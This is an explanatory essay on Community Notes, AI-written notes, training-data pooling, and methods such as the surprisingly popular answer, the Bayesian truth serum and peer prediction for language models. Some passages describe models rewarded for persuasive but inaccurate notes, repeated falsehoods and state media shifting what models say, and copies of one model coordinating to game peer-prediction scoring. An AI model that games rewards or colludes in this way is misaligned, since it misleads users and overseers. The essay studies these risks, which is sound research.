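*Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) reports that medical professionals judged 97 per cent of 205 notes on COVID-19 accurate. That is a good result, but the subject has plenty of published evidence. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) found less favourable results when it ran automated checks on health notes that contributors had rated helpful. The checks disagreed with the contributors about 14.0 per cent of these notes on grounds of correctness. Some notes cited sources that did not support them, and others misread their sources or drew conclusions that were too broad. The checks may have been wrong in some cases, but contributors were asked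 about helpfulness, and a well-written note can seem helpful without being right.

Wojcik and colleagues tested whether notes change what readers believe. In a survey of Twitter users, people who saw a misleading post with a note that the algorithm rated highly were about 26 per cent less likely to agree with it than people who saw the post without a note. In an earlier round, the reduction was 41 per cent for notes chosen by this type of algorithm and 22 per cent for notes that had simply won 84 per cent of the vote. In a live test, users who saw notes were 25 to 34 per cent less likely to like or share the posts.

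Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues (2026), in *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X*, found that X showed only 8.3 per cent of the notes written in the first four years of Community Notes, after an average delay of 26 hours. A note appeared on 13.55 per cent of the posts for which someone had proposed one. The post with the most proposals, Donald Trump's 2023 mugshot, attracted 90 notes, none of which reached the threshold for display.

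*Fact-check?* (2026) gives more recent figures on coverage, based on posts that users had asked X's chatbot Grok to check. Of the posts Grok judged false, 25.4 per cent received a note flagging them, and X displayed such a note on 27.5 per cent of those, so about 7 per cent of the posts Grok judged false carried a visible correction. Grok's verdicts can be wrong, but the gap is too large for its mistakes to explain much of it.

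Hostile raters could make coverage worse. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, ran X's published code on simulated raters and notes whose true helpfulness they knew. When every rater rated every note, the program withheld about 1 per cent of the helpful ones. With ratings as sparse as on X, it withheld more than 40 per cent, even though all the raters were honest. Once roughly 12 per cent of raters consistently marked down helpful notes, it published none of those notes. The screening step failed because that many hostile raters shifted the consensus it used to detect them. The exact figures depend on how the researchers modelled the raters.

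### Letting models write the notes

In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Li, De and colleagues (2025) proposed that language models write notes alongside people, while only people rate them. They argued that trust in the system depends on who judges the notes, regardless of who drafts them. They also proposed training models on the ratings, a method they called reinforcement learning from community feedback (RLCF).

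The reward model in RLCF, unlike the one in ordinary RLHF, would predict how different types of contributor would rate a new note. The system would combine those predictions into an expected helpfulness score and train the language model to write notes that score highly. A note that only one side liked would earn little reward. Li and colleagues warn that models might learn to write notes that are persuasive but inaccurate, or bland and inoffensive. Models might also produce more notes than people can rate, and discourage human writers.

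X admitted the first AI writer to Community Notes in September 2025. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work on the programme, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that the number of notes shown each day had risen by 86 per cent by September 2026. Their system, the Community Writer, wrote 52 per cent of the notes shown in June 2026 while using only 22 per cent of contributors' ratings. It draws partly on a version of Grok that they trained further on Community Notes data about what people had found helpful. Training on this kind of data is the central idea of RLCF.

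People still decide which notes X shows, but models increasingly filter the notes before people rate them. The Community Writer predicts which posts are worth a note, discards drafts that it predicts contributors will reject, and may delete a note after as few as three unfavourable ratings. This saves volunteers' time, but they may never properly consider a note that they would have rated better than the system predicted. Miller and colleagues report that 42 per cent of posts with a displayed note had no note proposed by a human. They take this to mean that contributors saw no need for an alternative, but some contributors may not have seen the post.

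In a separate field test, *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) compared 1,614 model-written notes with human notes on the same posts. Left-leaning, neutral and right-leaning raters all rated the model's notes higher on average, though the difference was smallest among right-leaning raters. X still showed a smaller share of the model's notes, 13.07 per cent against 18.02 per cent of the human notes. AI writers had to wait until enough users had flagged a post, so their notes usually arrived later and collected fewer ratings. When Li and Bakker counted only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, the model's notes scored slightly higher, 0.21 against 0.18. These ratings measure helpfulness, so they can't rule out the persuasive errors that the RLCF proposal warned about.

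Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, objects that a small group of hobbyists and researchers now holds power meant for a whole community. Keith Coleman, who runs the programme at X, replied that people clearly value the AI notes.

Since February 2026 X has also offered Collaborative Notes, which Grok drafts and then revises in response to contributors' suggestions. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) found that revision improved the notes, but only 1.8 per cent of them reached helpful status, compared with 14.1 per cent of AI-written and 9.0 per cent of human-written notes. The typical collaborative note had five raters, and most people who rated a first draft did not return to rate the second. Many of these notes were on posts that had attracted no other proposed notes, and those posts may have been harder cases.

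### Separate judgments or joint work?

*United We Align* argues that RLHF makes poor use of its annotators. A developer can hire more annotators or more capable ones, but each judges alone, and the developer adds up the results. Unlike Foldit players, the annotators can't combine their skills on a problem that none of them could solve individually. This is largely true of ordinary comparison data. For example, an annotator who has misread an employment study won't meet the colleague who could have explained it.

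It is unclear whether connecting annotators would help. Annotators' errors are more independent when they judge separately, and the Zurich students' guesses became less useful to an outsider once the students had seen one another's. Building something together is also a different task from judging a finished answer. *United We Align* proposes experiments on connecting crowds but has no results yet.

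Its main scientific support is *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, a 2010 study by Anita Woolley and colleagues. They gave 699 people, in groups of two to five, tasks such as puzzles, brainstorming and negotiation. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others, and a single statistical factor accounted for more than 40 per cent of the variation. The factor correlated at 0.26 with members' average social sensitivity, measured by having people read emotions from photographs of eyes. It correlated at 0.15 with members' average intelligence and at 0.19 with the intelligence of the cleverest member.

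*United We Align* concludes that coordination matters more than individual ability, but its numbers are weak support for that. A correlation of 0.26 accounts for about 7 per cent of the variation between groups, and with fewer than 200 groups, the difference between 0.26 and 0.19 could easily be chance. The study also compared groups with other groups, so it can't show that a group is more intelligent than its best member.

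Later researchers disagreed about both findings. In *Smart Groups of Smart People*, Bates and Gupta (2017) ran three studies and found that members' individual intelligence explained most of the differences between groups. Credé and Howardson (2017) reanalysed published data and argued that the evidence for a general factor was weak, partly because a few groups that made little effort could produce the same pattern. Woolley and two colleagues published a reply defending the factor. In *Quantifying Collective Intelligence in Human Groups*, Riedl, Kim and colleagues (2021), including Woolley, pooled 22 studies covering 1,356 groups. They again found a general factor, and reported that how a group worked together predicted it better than its members' skills did. The larger dataset makes the factor more credible, but researchers still dispute how much individual ability matters.

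### Are people contributing less?

Much of language models' knowledge comes from sites where people answered one another's questions in public. When someone asks a chatbot instead, the exchange usually stays private. Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large Language Models Reduce Public Knowledge Sharing on Online Q&A Platforms*, compared the programming site Stack Overflow with similar Russian and Chinese sites, where access to ChatGPT was limited, and with mathematics forums, where early ChatGPT was less useful. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow fell by about 25 per cent relative to these sites. The quality of the remaining posts did not change noticeably, which suggests that the site was losing more than trivial questions. By December 2025 users were asking fewer than 5,000 questions a month, down from around 200,000 at the peak in 2014.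 The decline began years before ChatGPT, so language models can't have caused all of it.

The evidence for Wikipedia is more mixed. *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (Lyu, Siderius and colleagues, 2025) found that editing and readership fell more for new, popular articles that resembled ChatGPT's answers than for articles that did not. In October 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, reported that human page views were about 8 per cent lower than a year earlier. It blamed AI answers and social media, and warned that fewer visitors could mean fewer volunteers. But page views do not measure editing, and the comparison between articles does not show how much Wikipedia lost overall.

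Community Notes also lost writers in 2025. The number of people writing at least one note a month fell by 8.4 per cent, according to Indicator, although the number writing in Japanese grew by 8 per cent. AI writers arrived only in September, so they probably did not start the decline. They could deepen it, however, since Mohammadi and colleagues cite research showing that first-time writers are more likely to continue if X publishes their note.

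## Does training on many people's text pool what they know?

Wikipedia and Community Notes publish their rules for combining contributions. In pretraining, the developer only trains the model to predict the next piece of text, and a pooling rule follows from that. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) works out what the rule is and when it produces a model that outperforms everyone it learned from.

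### An average of everyone who wrote

Zhang and colleagues use "expert" for anyone who contributes training data, however skilled. Asked question x, expert i gives answer y with probability f_i(y|x). The training data consist of many questions, each answered by an expert picked at random. For each answer in the data, the model incurs a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability it gave that answer, so improbable answers cost more. The average penalty is lowest when the model gives every answer exactly the probability with which it turns up in the data. With k experts, that probability is

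(1/k) × (f_1(y|x) + … + f_k(y|x)).

This is linear pooling with equal weights. If some people wrote more than others about a question, they have proportionally larger weights.

A model that perfectly imitates a group of experts can't do better on average than the best of them. Suppose each answer gets a score for quality. The model's probability for each answer is the average of the experts' probabilities, so its expected score is the average of their expected scores, which can't exceed the highest one. More data or a bigger model would not help, because the proof already assumes unlimited data and perfect learning.

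Changing the temperature can help. At a temperature of 1, the model draws answers in proportion to their probabilities. A lower temperature favours the likelier answers by raising each probability to the power of 1 divided by the temperature and rescaling the results to sum to 1. Near zero, the model nearly always gives its most probable answer.

Suppose three experts answer a question with three possible answers, of which A is correct:

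| | A (correct) | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Expert 2 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Expert 3 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Model at temperature 1 (the average) | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Model at temperature 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Model at temperature 0.25 | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Model near temperature 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

At temperature 1, the model is right 40 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for Expert 1. At 0.25 it is slightly more accurate than Expert 1, and near zero it is always right.

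Zhang and colleagues describe this as an implicit majority vote. The comparison is a little loose, because the experts' favourite answers here are A, C and B, so a real vote would be a tie. The model instead adds up the experts' probabilities, and A has the highest total. In one of the paper's illustrations, two experts each favour a different wrong move in a game, but the average of their probabilities favours the right move.

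Low temperature makes the model less accurate when experts share a mistake. If Expert 3's probabilities were 0.20, 0.10 and 0.70, the averages would be 0.40, 0.17 and 0.43. At a temperature near zero, the model would then always answer C, which is wrong, while at temperature 1 it would be right 40 per cent of the time. Correlated errors limit juries in the same way.

A model can also outperform its source when it learns from only one expert. Zhang and colleagues prove that low temperature helps a model trained on a single expert who knows the right answers but sometimes answers at random. A model that outperforms its sources may therefore have removed their random errors without combining any knowledge.

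### Chess players rated 1000

To test the theory, Zhang and colleagues trained small models of 50 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on records of games from the chess site Lichess. Each model learned to predict the next character in a game's list of moves. It was not given a board, the rules or the players' ratings. The researchers trained one model only on games by players rated up to 1000, another on games by players up to 1300 and a third on games by players up to 1500. They then rated the models by having each play 300 games against the chess program Stockfish.

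At a temperature of 0.001, the chess models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. Weaker players often play sensibly until they blunder, and different players blunder in different ways, so averaging their choices puts most of the probability on sound moves. In games played by the first model, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 increased the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 22.6 to 29.6 per cent. Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning rose by about two percentage points on average, with much larger gains in a few positions.

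The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to less diverse data. In positions that occurred often enough to compare, moves varied most in the dataset capped at 1000 and least in the one capped at 1500. That fits the theory, but there were only three datasets, and most middlegame positions are too rare for the comparison. Another possibility is that a model of this size, playing without a board, can't get much beyond 1500.

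The researchers also found that several language models answered questions about Wikipedia passages better at lower temperatures. They stress that removing errors in this way is not evidence that a model can find solutions that no human expert could.

### Denoising, selection and generalisation

Majority voting is only one way for a group to do better than its members. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), by some of the same researchers, distinguishes three. In skill denoising, the effect in the chess experiment, scattered errors cancel out. Skill selection relies on the expert who knows the subject, and skill generalisation combines facts that no single expert has all of.

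Selection can work even at temperature 1, because people don't write equally about everything. Suppose a labour economist is right about employment 90 per cent of the time and about rents 50 per cent of the time, and a housing economist is the reverse. If each writes half of the text on both subjects, a model that imitates them is right 70 per cent of the time, the same as either economist averaged over the two subjects. If each writes 80 per cent of the text on their own subject, the model is right 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 50 = 82 per cent of the time. If each writes only 20 per cent of the text on their own subject, the figure falls to 58 per cent.

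Abreu and colleagues prove a general condition for two experts, a and b. Let r_a(x) and r_b(x) be their expected scores on question x, and let g(a|x) and g(b|x) be their shares of the text about it. The model can beat both only if the average of

(r_a(x) − r_b(x)) × (g(a|x) − g(b|x))

over all questions is positive. In other words, the better expert on a question must also tend to be the one who writes more about it. In the economists' case the two differences are 0.4 and 0.6, with matching signs, so the average is 0.24.

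This is still linear pooling, but the weights change from question to question. They also depend on the question's wording and language, which affect whose text it resembles. A model may therefore draw on different writers when someone rephrases a question, and training doesn't guarantee that its answers will be consistent.

To test the three routes, Abreu and colleagues built a large network of facts about fictional people and places, so that no model could already know them. Each simulated expert received its own version of the network, with some facts replaced by errors, and wrote short paragraphs from it. The researchers trained models on these paragraphs and tested how the models completed sentences such as "The [relation] of [name] is".

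In the denoising test, each expert had only 20 per cent of the facts right. A model trained on 100 such experts answered more than 80 per cent of the questions correctly at temperature zero, but at temperature 1 its accuracy stayed close to the experts' own. The high accuracy at temperature zero makes sense because the correct answer came up about 20 times among the 100 experts, while the 80 or so errors were spread over many different names.

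To test selection, the researchers divided the facts into 5,000 subjects and made experts more likely to write about the subjects they knew. Even when each expert knew 1 per cent of the facts, a model trained on enough experts came close to perfect accuracy. Accuracy rose as experts kept more closely to their own subjects. Abreu and colleagues present selection as the answer to misconceptions that non-experts share. But they appear to have drawn each simulated expert's errors separately, so denoising may account for part of the success.

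Generalisation proved harder. Suppose one expert knows who directed a film and another knows where that director was born. Neither can say where the film's director was born, but a model trained on both might, which is the kind of pooling the earlier urn example called for. Abreu and colleagues trained a model with a billion parameters on single facts, plus 80,000 examples that each joined two facts from one expert's subject. The model answered 34 per cent of questions that joined facts from different experts, compared with 20 per cent for simple guessing strategies. Phrasing the single facts in more varied ways raised this to 37 per cent.

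Accuracy rose above 60 per cent when the model first wrote out the intermediate step, the director's name. Each step then needs only a fact that some expert has stated, so the problem becomes selection. Chatbots now commonly write out such steps before answering, which should help them combine facts that no single writer had put together.

### When sources contradict one another

Errors in these simulations were random, but when people disagree in writing, many of them often make the same errors. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested how much this matters by training small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one, in the same format.

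In one version of the data, the errors were random. For example, 3(2x + 5) − 4x equals 2x + 15, but a wrong solution might end in 2x + 11. In another version, the errors in each type of problem all followed the same false rule, such as expanding a(b + c) as ab + c. The wrong answer to the example above would then be 2x + 5.

Researchers usually test such a model by checking whether it gives the correct answer more probability than one particular wrong answer. This exaggerates any tendency to favour correct answers. Suppose the model only reproduces the frequencies in its training text, and gives half its probability to the correct answer and half to errors. If it can't predict which of 12 possible errors will appear, each error gets about 4 per cent. The correct answer, at 50 per cent, then beats every error it is compared with, even though the errors together are just as probable.

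Krestnikov instead added up the probabilities of all the wrong answers that the error generator could produce, and measured the correct answer's share of the total:

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + sum of P(each possible wrong answer)).

A model that only matches frequencies scores exactly 50 per cent, however many forms the errors take. The results, in per cent, were:

| Parameters | Random errors, correct answer's share | Random errors, usual pairwise test | One false rule, correct answer's share |
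|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6 | 71.7 | 43.5 |
| 12 million | 31.6 | 84.1 | 45.8 |
| 26 million | 44.1 | 89.2 | 46.4 |
| 86 million | 59.0 | 87.4 | 48.8 |

When the errors were random, the model with 86 million parameters gave the correct answer nine points more than frequency matching would. The pairwise test suggested a gain of 37 points. Smaller models showed no preference for the correct answer on the stricter measure, although a bias in the measure explains part of their low scores. They gave some probability to wrong answers that had never appeared, and the smallest model did so even after training on a related set of problems without any errors. On a second dataset, in which correct and incorrect solutions belonged to different problems, a preference of about eight points appeared at 12 million parameters.

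The correct answer had no advantage over one consistent false rule at any size. Its share fell slightly below 50 per cent, mainly because the false solutions were a little shorter and models tend to assign more probability to shorter text. Among solutions of equal length, its share was between 46.7 and 49.3 per cent.

Frequency also mattered more when the errors were consistent. The model preferred the false answer in 72 per cent of comparisons when false solutions made up 60 per cent of the data, and in 90 per cent when they made up 80 per cent. (The pairwise test is fair here because each problem has only one false answer.) But when the data contained four different random errors for every correct solution, the model gave the correct answer 36 per cent of the probability, compared with the 20 per cent it would have given by matching the frequencies in the data.

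These findings agree with the account of low temperature in *Transcendence*. Because the errors are split among different wrong answers, the pairwise test is a misleading measure of preference, but the correct answer is also the most probable one. A user who gets the model's top answer may therefore get the right one even if training gave truth no extra weight. When Krestnikov had the 86-million-parameter models solve new problems by always choosing the most probable next character, those trained on random errors got 52.8 per cent right, while those trained on consistent errors got 35.5 per cent.

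### What Krestnikov withdrew

The paper's title reflects an explanation that the author no longer claims to have established. Predicting text well is mathematically equivalent to compressing it. A few true rules cover all the correct solutions, while random errors have to be stored one by one, so a model with limited room might learn the rules rather than the errors because the rules take less space. If so, a model should also be less likely to learn a complicated set of false rules than a simple one.

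An earlier version of the paper seemed to confirm this. When Krestnikov increased the number of false rules per type of problem from one to two, the pairwise score rose from 47 to 79 per cent. But the rise came entirely from splitting the errors between two forms, and on the new measure the correct answer's share barely changed, from 47.9 to 47.8 per cent. A second experiment used a single false rule that required the model to store between 1 and 64 numbers. Its results also appeared to support the theory, but the effect disappeared when Krestnikov counted every possible wrong answer.

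Krestnikov therefore withdrew the claims that a model's preference for truth grows with the complexity of the falsehood, that consistent errors do better than the truth, and that the preference for truth over random errors appears in models of every size.

How predictable the errors are seems to matter more than how complex they are. In models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, the correct answer's share was about 55 to 57 per cent with random errors and about 50 per cent with one false rule. It fell to about 44 per cent when a digit in the problem determined which error appeared, a pattern the models could learn. The correct answer was still more probable than the particular error in the data, so the models may have become less sure of the correct answer without preferring the false system.

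In one exception, a false rule that corrupted only the first multiplication in a solution left the correct answer with 55.6 per cent at 86 million parameters, although the rule was perfectly consistent. Krestnikov has no measured explanation for this, so it remains unclear which consistent errors a model can resist.

Even the largest of these models are far smaller than those behind today's chatbots, about which Krestnikov makes no claims. Mathematical text is also unusual because the researcher can list every possible error. In a test on Wikipedia paragraphs, Krestnikov replaced each name consistently, for instance turning every "France" into "Japan". The models did not favour the original paragraphs, which suggests the finding on consistent errors extends beyond mathematics. The corresponding test with random replacements could not measure a preference for truth, because there were too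 many possible errors to count.

Unlike the false rules in these experiments, real falsehoods also often conflict with other things people have written. A false claim that a basic income reduced employment in a town may contradict the town's payroll records, its newspapers and the studies that used them. A large model trained on all of this might learn to discount the claim. Krestnikov's main experiments contain little of that kind of evidence, so they show only that predicting text doesn't by itself favour truth over a consistent error. The next section covers methods that reward truth directly.

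### Repeating a falsehood

Developers often update a model by continuing its pretraining on newer text. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Layer of Truth*, tested what happens when that text contradicts facts the model has already learned. They paired each of 52 facts with a plausible false alternative, such as that the tiger, not the cheetah, is the fastest land animal. They wrote both versions in many styles, including encyclopaedia entries, news and forum posts, and continued training models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on different mixtures.

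When 10 per cent of the new text was false, the models gave the false answer 5 to 9 per cent of the time. This rose to 27 to 33 per cent when half the text was false, and to more than 55 per cent, with a maximum of about 64, when 90 or 100 per cent was false. The paper's abstract suggests that half-false text is enough to pass 55 per cent, but the detailed results don't support that. The share of unclear answers changed little, so the models mostly switched from the right answer to the wrong one without first giving unclear answers. The switch often came suddenly, after a long period of stable answers.

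Training on half-false text changed well under half of the answers, perhaps because the original pretraining still tilted the model towards the truth. The setting was also artificial, since the extra training covered almost nothing except these facts, whereas a false claim in a normal update would be a tiny part of the text. The experiment shows that repeating one consistent falsehood can replace something a model had learned, but not how much repetition that would take in practice.

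A model can also keep both versions. *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025) describes training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on altered facts and then asking it about each fact in ten different ways. Of the facts the model knew beforehand, it gave only the correct answer for 12.2 per cent and only the altered answer for 29.1 per cent. For 37.2 per cent it gave each answer at least once, and for the rest it gave neither. A person who had read both versions might notice the conflict and try to resolve it, but pretraining doesn't require a model to do so as long as it predicts each kind of text well.

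### One source, millions of pages

A single organisation can supply a large part of the web text that a model is trained on about a subject. In China, the government sends newspapers scripts to print. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training models, for long passages that matched about 730,000 articles the state had scripted or selected. More than 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64 per cent, which is about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share that matched ranged from about 3 to 24 per cent, depending on the keyword.

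Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. The rest were elsewhere on the web, where they could look like the work of many independent writers. A thousand copies of one script influence a model that learns frequencies much as a thousand people who reached the same view separately would, unless the developer detects and removes the copies.

Waight and colleagues then further pretrained Llama 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters, on different kinds of Chinese text. After only 6,400 scripted articles, its answers to questions in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80 per cent of the time. Other Chinese text had a similar but weaker effect. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while the one trained on scripted news answered no and described a "people's democracy".

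The researchers could not alter the training data of commercial models, so they compared answers in different languages. GPT-3.5 was more favourable to China's leaders and institutions when asked in Chinese than in English. Across 37 countries whose main language is spoken mostly within their borders, models also portrayed governments more favourably where the state had more control over the media. These comparisons are correlational, and people who write in a country's language may like its government more for other reasons. But together with the Llama experiment, they make it likely that state media have some influence. Solomon Messing, a co-author of the paper, later found that newer models complete distinctive state-media phrases from memory considerably more often than the models in the original study did.

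The problem may be worse in languages with little text online. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) estimates that state media make up 17.8 per cent of all web data in Uyghur, a language spoken mainly in western China.

Some developers filter training text that they think misrepresents what people believe. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes a model for European languages, explains why its developers filter Russian-language text on subjects such as the war in Ukraine and LGBT rights. They argue that this text tends to reflect a single viewpoint because the law suppresses the alternatives, so its frequency is weak evidence of what people in Russia believe. The argument is reasonable, but it makes the developer responsible for deciding which apparent agreement is genuine.

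### What is true and what sounds true

TruthfulQA, a test that Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans published in 2022, was an early attempt to measure whether models repeat common misconceptions. It has 817 questions that many people would get wrong. *DISCO* (2025) gives the example of a question that asks which company makes the objectively best razor. The right answer is that no razor is objectively the best, but models often named Gillette, probably because they had learned its advertising slogan. According to *Certainty robustness* (2026), larger models were sometimes less truthful than smaller ones because they had learned popular errors more thoroughly. Linear pooling would predict this, since a model that imitates text better comes closer to what people actually write.

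TruthfulQA is now of limited use. It has replaced its original multiple-choice format, which models could exploit, with a choice between one true and one false answer, and current models come close to the human score on it. But Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, found that the true answer can often be identified from the wording alone. A simple program that used only features such as length, hedging and the number of negative words, without the question, identified the true answers with 68.9 per cent accuracy. True answers often contain a "no" or "not" because the questions concern misconceptions. Namjoo and colleagues have released a cleaned set of 476 pairs on which the program does little better than chance.

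A good score on TruthfulQA is also weak evidence that a model is accurate about other facts. In the experiment by Churina and colleagues, TruthfulQA scores stayed largely stable while the models' answers about the altered facts changed.

A newer test, in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026), separates truth from plausibility more directly. Researchers showed models obviously true and obviously false statements, labelled as such, including the false claim that the Renaissance began in Japan. They then asked about common misconceptions and about surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year. A model that judges by how plausible a statement sounds will do well on the examples and badly on the later statements.

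The researchers gave this test to saved copies of two families of open models from different points in pretraining. The models switched suddenly back and forth between judging by truth and judging by plausibility, even after training on trillions of words and word fragments. Wen and colleagues saw the same pattern on other tasks. In an arithmetic test with a tempting false pattern, the score of a model with 32 billion parameters fell from 81 per cent to 0 and recovered to 81.7 per cent within a small fraction of its training, while its scores on ordinary benchmarks stayed stable.

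The labels on the statements fit both truth and plausibility, so a model that judged by plausibility was still consistent with them. The switching therefore suggests that pretraining teaches models to make both distinctions, and that the most recent training data may affect which one they use. Wen and colleagues could keep performance on the arithmetic test consistently high or consistently low by selecting the data for further pretraining, but they did not try this for the test of truth. Larger models used the better strategy more often across the tests, but they too switched back on harder tasks.

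## Can training reward truth instead of agreement?

Developers can use post-training to correct widely repeated errors that a model learned in pretraining, but rewarding agreement would reinforce them. Suppose ten people judge whether a change in benefits reduced employment in one town. Seven have read a misleading newspaper report and say it did. Three, including a payroll clerk, know it didn't. If each person's reward is the share of the other nine who gave the same answer, the seven get 0.67 each and the three get 0.22. The clerk could get 0.78 by lying. A reward model trained on the ten judgments would also push a chatbot towards the newspaper's mistake.

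To reward a correct minority, a developer has to ask people for more than their answers, or wait for events to settle the question.

### Answers that are more popular than people expect

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) describes asking people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg, but most people said yes, probably because Philadelphia is the state's big, famous city. Giving confident people more weight didn't help, because those who said no were about as confident as those who said yes. So the researchers also asked people to predict what percentage of others would say yes. Their method picks the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets more votes than people predicted.

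Suppose 65 per cent of people answer yes and predict, on average, that 90 per cent will say the same. The other 35 per cent have heard of Harrisburg but know that the mistake is common, so they predict that 70 per cent will say yes. The average prediction for "yes" is 0.65 × 90 + 0.35 × 70 = 83 per cent, which leaves 17 per cent for "no". Since 35 per cent actually answer no, "no" is surprisingly popular.

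Prelec and his co-authors explain the method by imagining two possible worlds. In one, Philadelphia is not the capital and 60 per cent of people say yes. In the other, it is the capital and 90 per cent say yes. People know both percentages but not which world they live in, so they predict a yes vote between 60 and 90 per cent. Philadelphia is not in fact the capital, so the actual yes vote in a large group is 60 per cent, below almost everyone's prediction. The method can therefore identify the right answer without a majority, as long as that answer gets more votes than it would if it were wrong.

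No rule that uses only votes and confidence can do this reliably. Prelec and colleagues proved it with a model of two questions, the second being whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, which it is. Ideal reasoners give the same votes with the same confidence on both, and only their predictions differ:

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Share who say yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who say yes | 67% | 67% |
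| Confidence of those who say no | 83% | 83% |
| Average prediction of the share who say yes | 81% | 42% |
| Right answer | No | Yes |

Across 490 real questions, the method made 21.3 per cent fewer errors than majority voting. The reduction was 48 per cent for questions about state capitals but only 14 per cent for general knowledge. Most predictions on the general knowledge questions were close to an even split, so they rarely overturned the majority.

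The researchers also asked people to price works of art. Most people know that few works sell for more than $30,000, and a vote counts this shared knowledge once for every voter. For a work worth $100,000, the average art professional had a 30 per cent chance of placing it above $30,000, but a majority of the professionals did so only 10 per cent of the time. The surprisingly popular method corrected for this by classifying a work as expensive once about a quarter of voters judged it so.

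The method fails when the evidence available to everyone is misleading, since it can only find the answer that best fits that evidence. It also fails when people misjudge what others believe. If 15 per cent of a population believe a conspiracy theory and people expect the figure to be 5 per cent, the theory is surprisingly popular. The proof excludes this case by assuming that people know how the votes would divide if each answer were true. People could also cheat by predicting a low vote for the answer they want to win.

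### Paying for honesty without an answer key

Prelec had already proposed a way to discourage such cheating in 2004. The Bayesian truth serum gives each person a score based on their own answer and on their predictions of other people's answers. Someone who gives answer k scores

ln(x_k / ȳ_k) + α × Σ_j x_j × ln(y_j / x_j).

Here x_k is the share of people who gave answer k, ȳ_k is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share, and y_j is this person's prediction for answer j. The sum runs over all possible answers, and α is a positive number that sets how much predictions count.

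In the invented Philadelphia example, the geometric means are about 82 per cent for yes and 15 per cent for no. The first part of the formula gives people who said no a score of ln(0.35/0.15), or about 0.87, and people who said yes a score of ln(0.65/0.82), or about −0.24. The second part penalises inaccurate predictions. When α is 1, it subtracts 0.23 from the scores of those who said yes and only 0.01 from the scores of those who said no.

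Honest answers score well because people can reasonably treat their own opinion as a small piece of evidence about everyone else's. Someone who liked a film has reason to give a higher estimate of its popularity than someone who disliked it. She therefore expects "I liked it" to be more common than people predict on average, so that is her best answer. The second part of the formula is highest, on average, when she reports her real prediction. No one can expect to gain by lying if everyone else is honest, which game theorists call an equilibrium.

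The argument assumes a large group whose members start with the same beliefs about how opinions might be distributed and revise them based only on their own opinion. The survey's organiser doesn't have to know these starting beliefs. The truth serum belongs to a wider family of methods called peer prediction, which score people by how well their reports help to predict other people's. Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser published an early peer prediction method in 2005 that did require the organiser to know the starting beliefs.

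*Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* describes tests in which people said which brand names and scientific terms they recognised. A third of the items were invented. The scoring formula heavily penalised people who claimed to recognise those, and paying people by their scores made them more truthful.

An honest answer can still be wrong, and some questions have no right answer. *Collective Revelation* points out that the truth serum works even for questions like whether someone prefers red or white wine. A developer could use it to learn people's honest preferences, but not to decide which of them a chatbot should follow.

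Honesty is also not the only equilibrium. If everyone reversed their real answers and predicted the others' reversed answers, they would all score the same as if they had been honest, because the formula depends only on the counts. In some peer-prediction schemes, people can also settle on giving the same answer every time without thinking about the question. Strangers would struggle to coordinate a reversal, but it might be easier for copies of one language model.

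### Peer prediction for language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, used peer prediction to evaluate and train language models. Several models, the participants, answer a question. A separate and often much smaller model, called the expert, estimates how probable participant B's answer is. It then reads participant A's answer and estimates again. A's score is

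ln(probability of B's answer after reading A's) − ln(probability before).

A gains 0.92 if the probability rises from 0.2 to 0.5, and loses 0.69 if it falls from 0.2 to 0.1. The procedure repeats this for every pair of participants and averages the results. For training, the researchers paired the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each question and used direct preference optimisation, which makes a model more likely to give the better answer in each pair.

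The idea is that an informed answer helps predict less informed ones more than they help predict it. For example, a student who has solved a tricky problem can often guess what mistakes others will make, but those mistakes don't help anyone predict the right solution.

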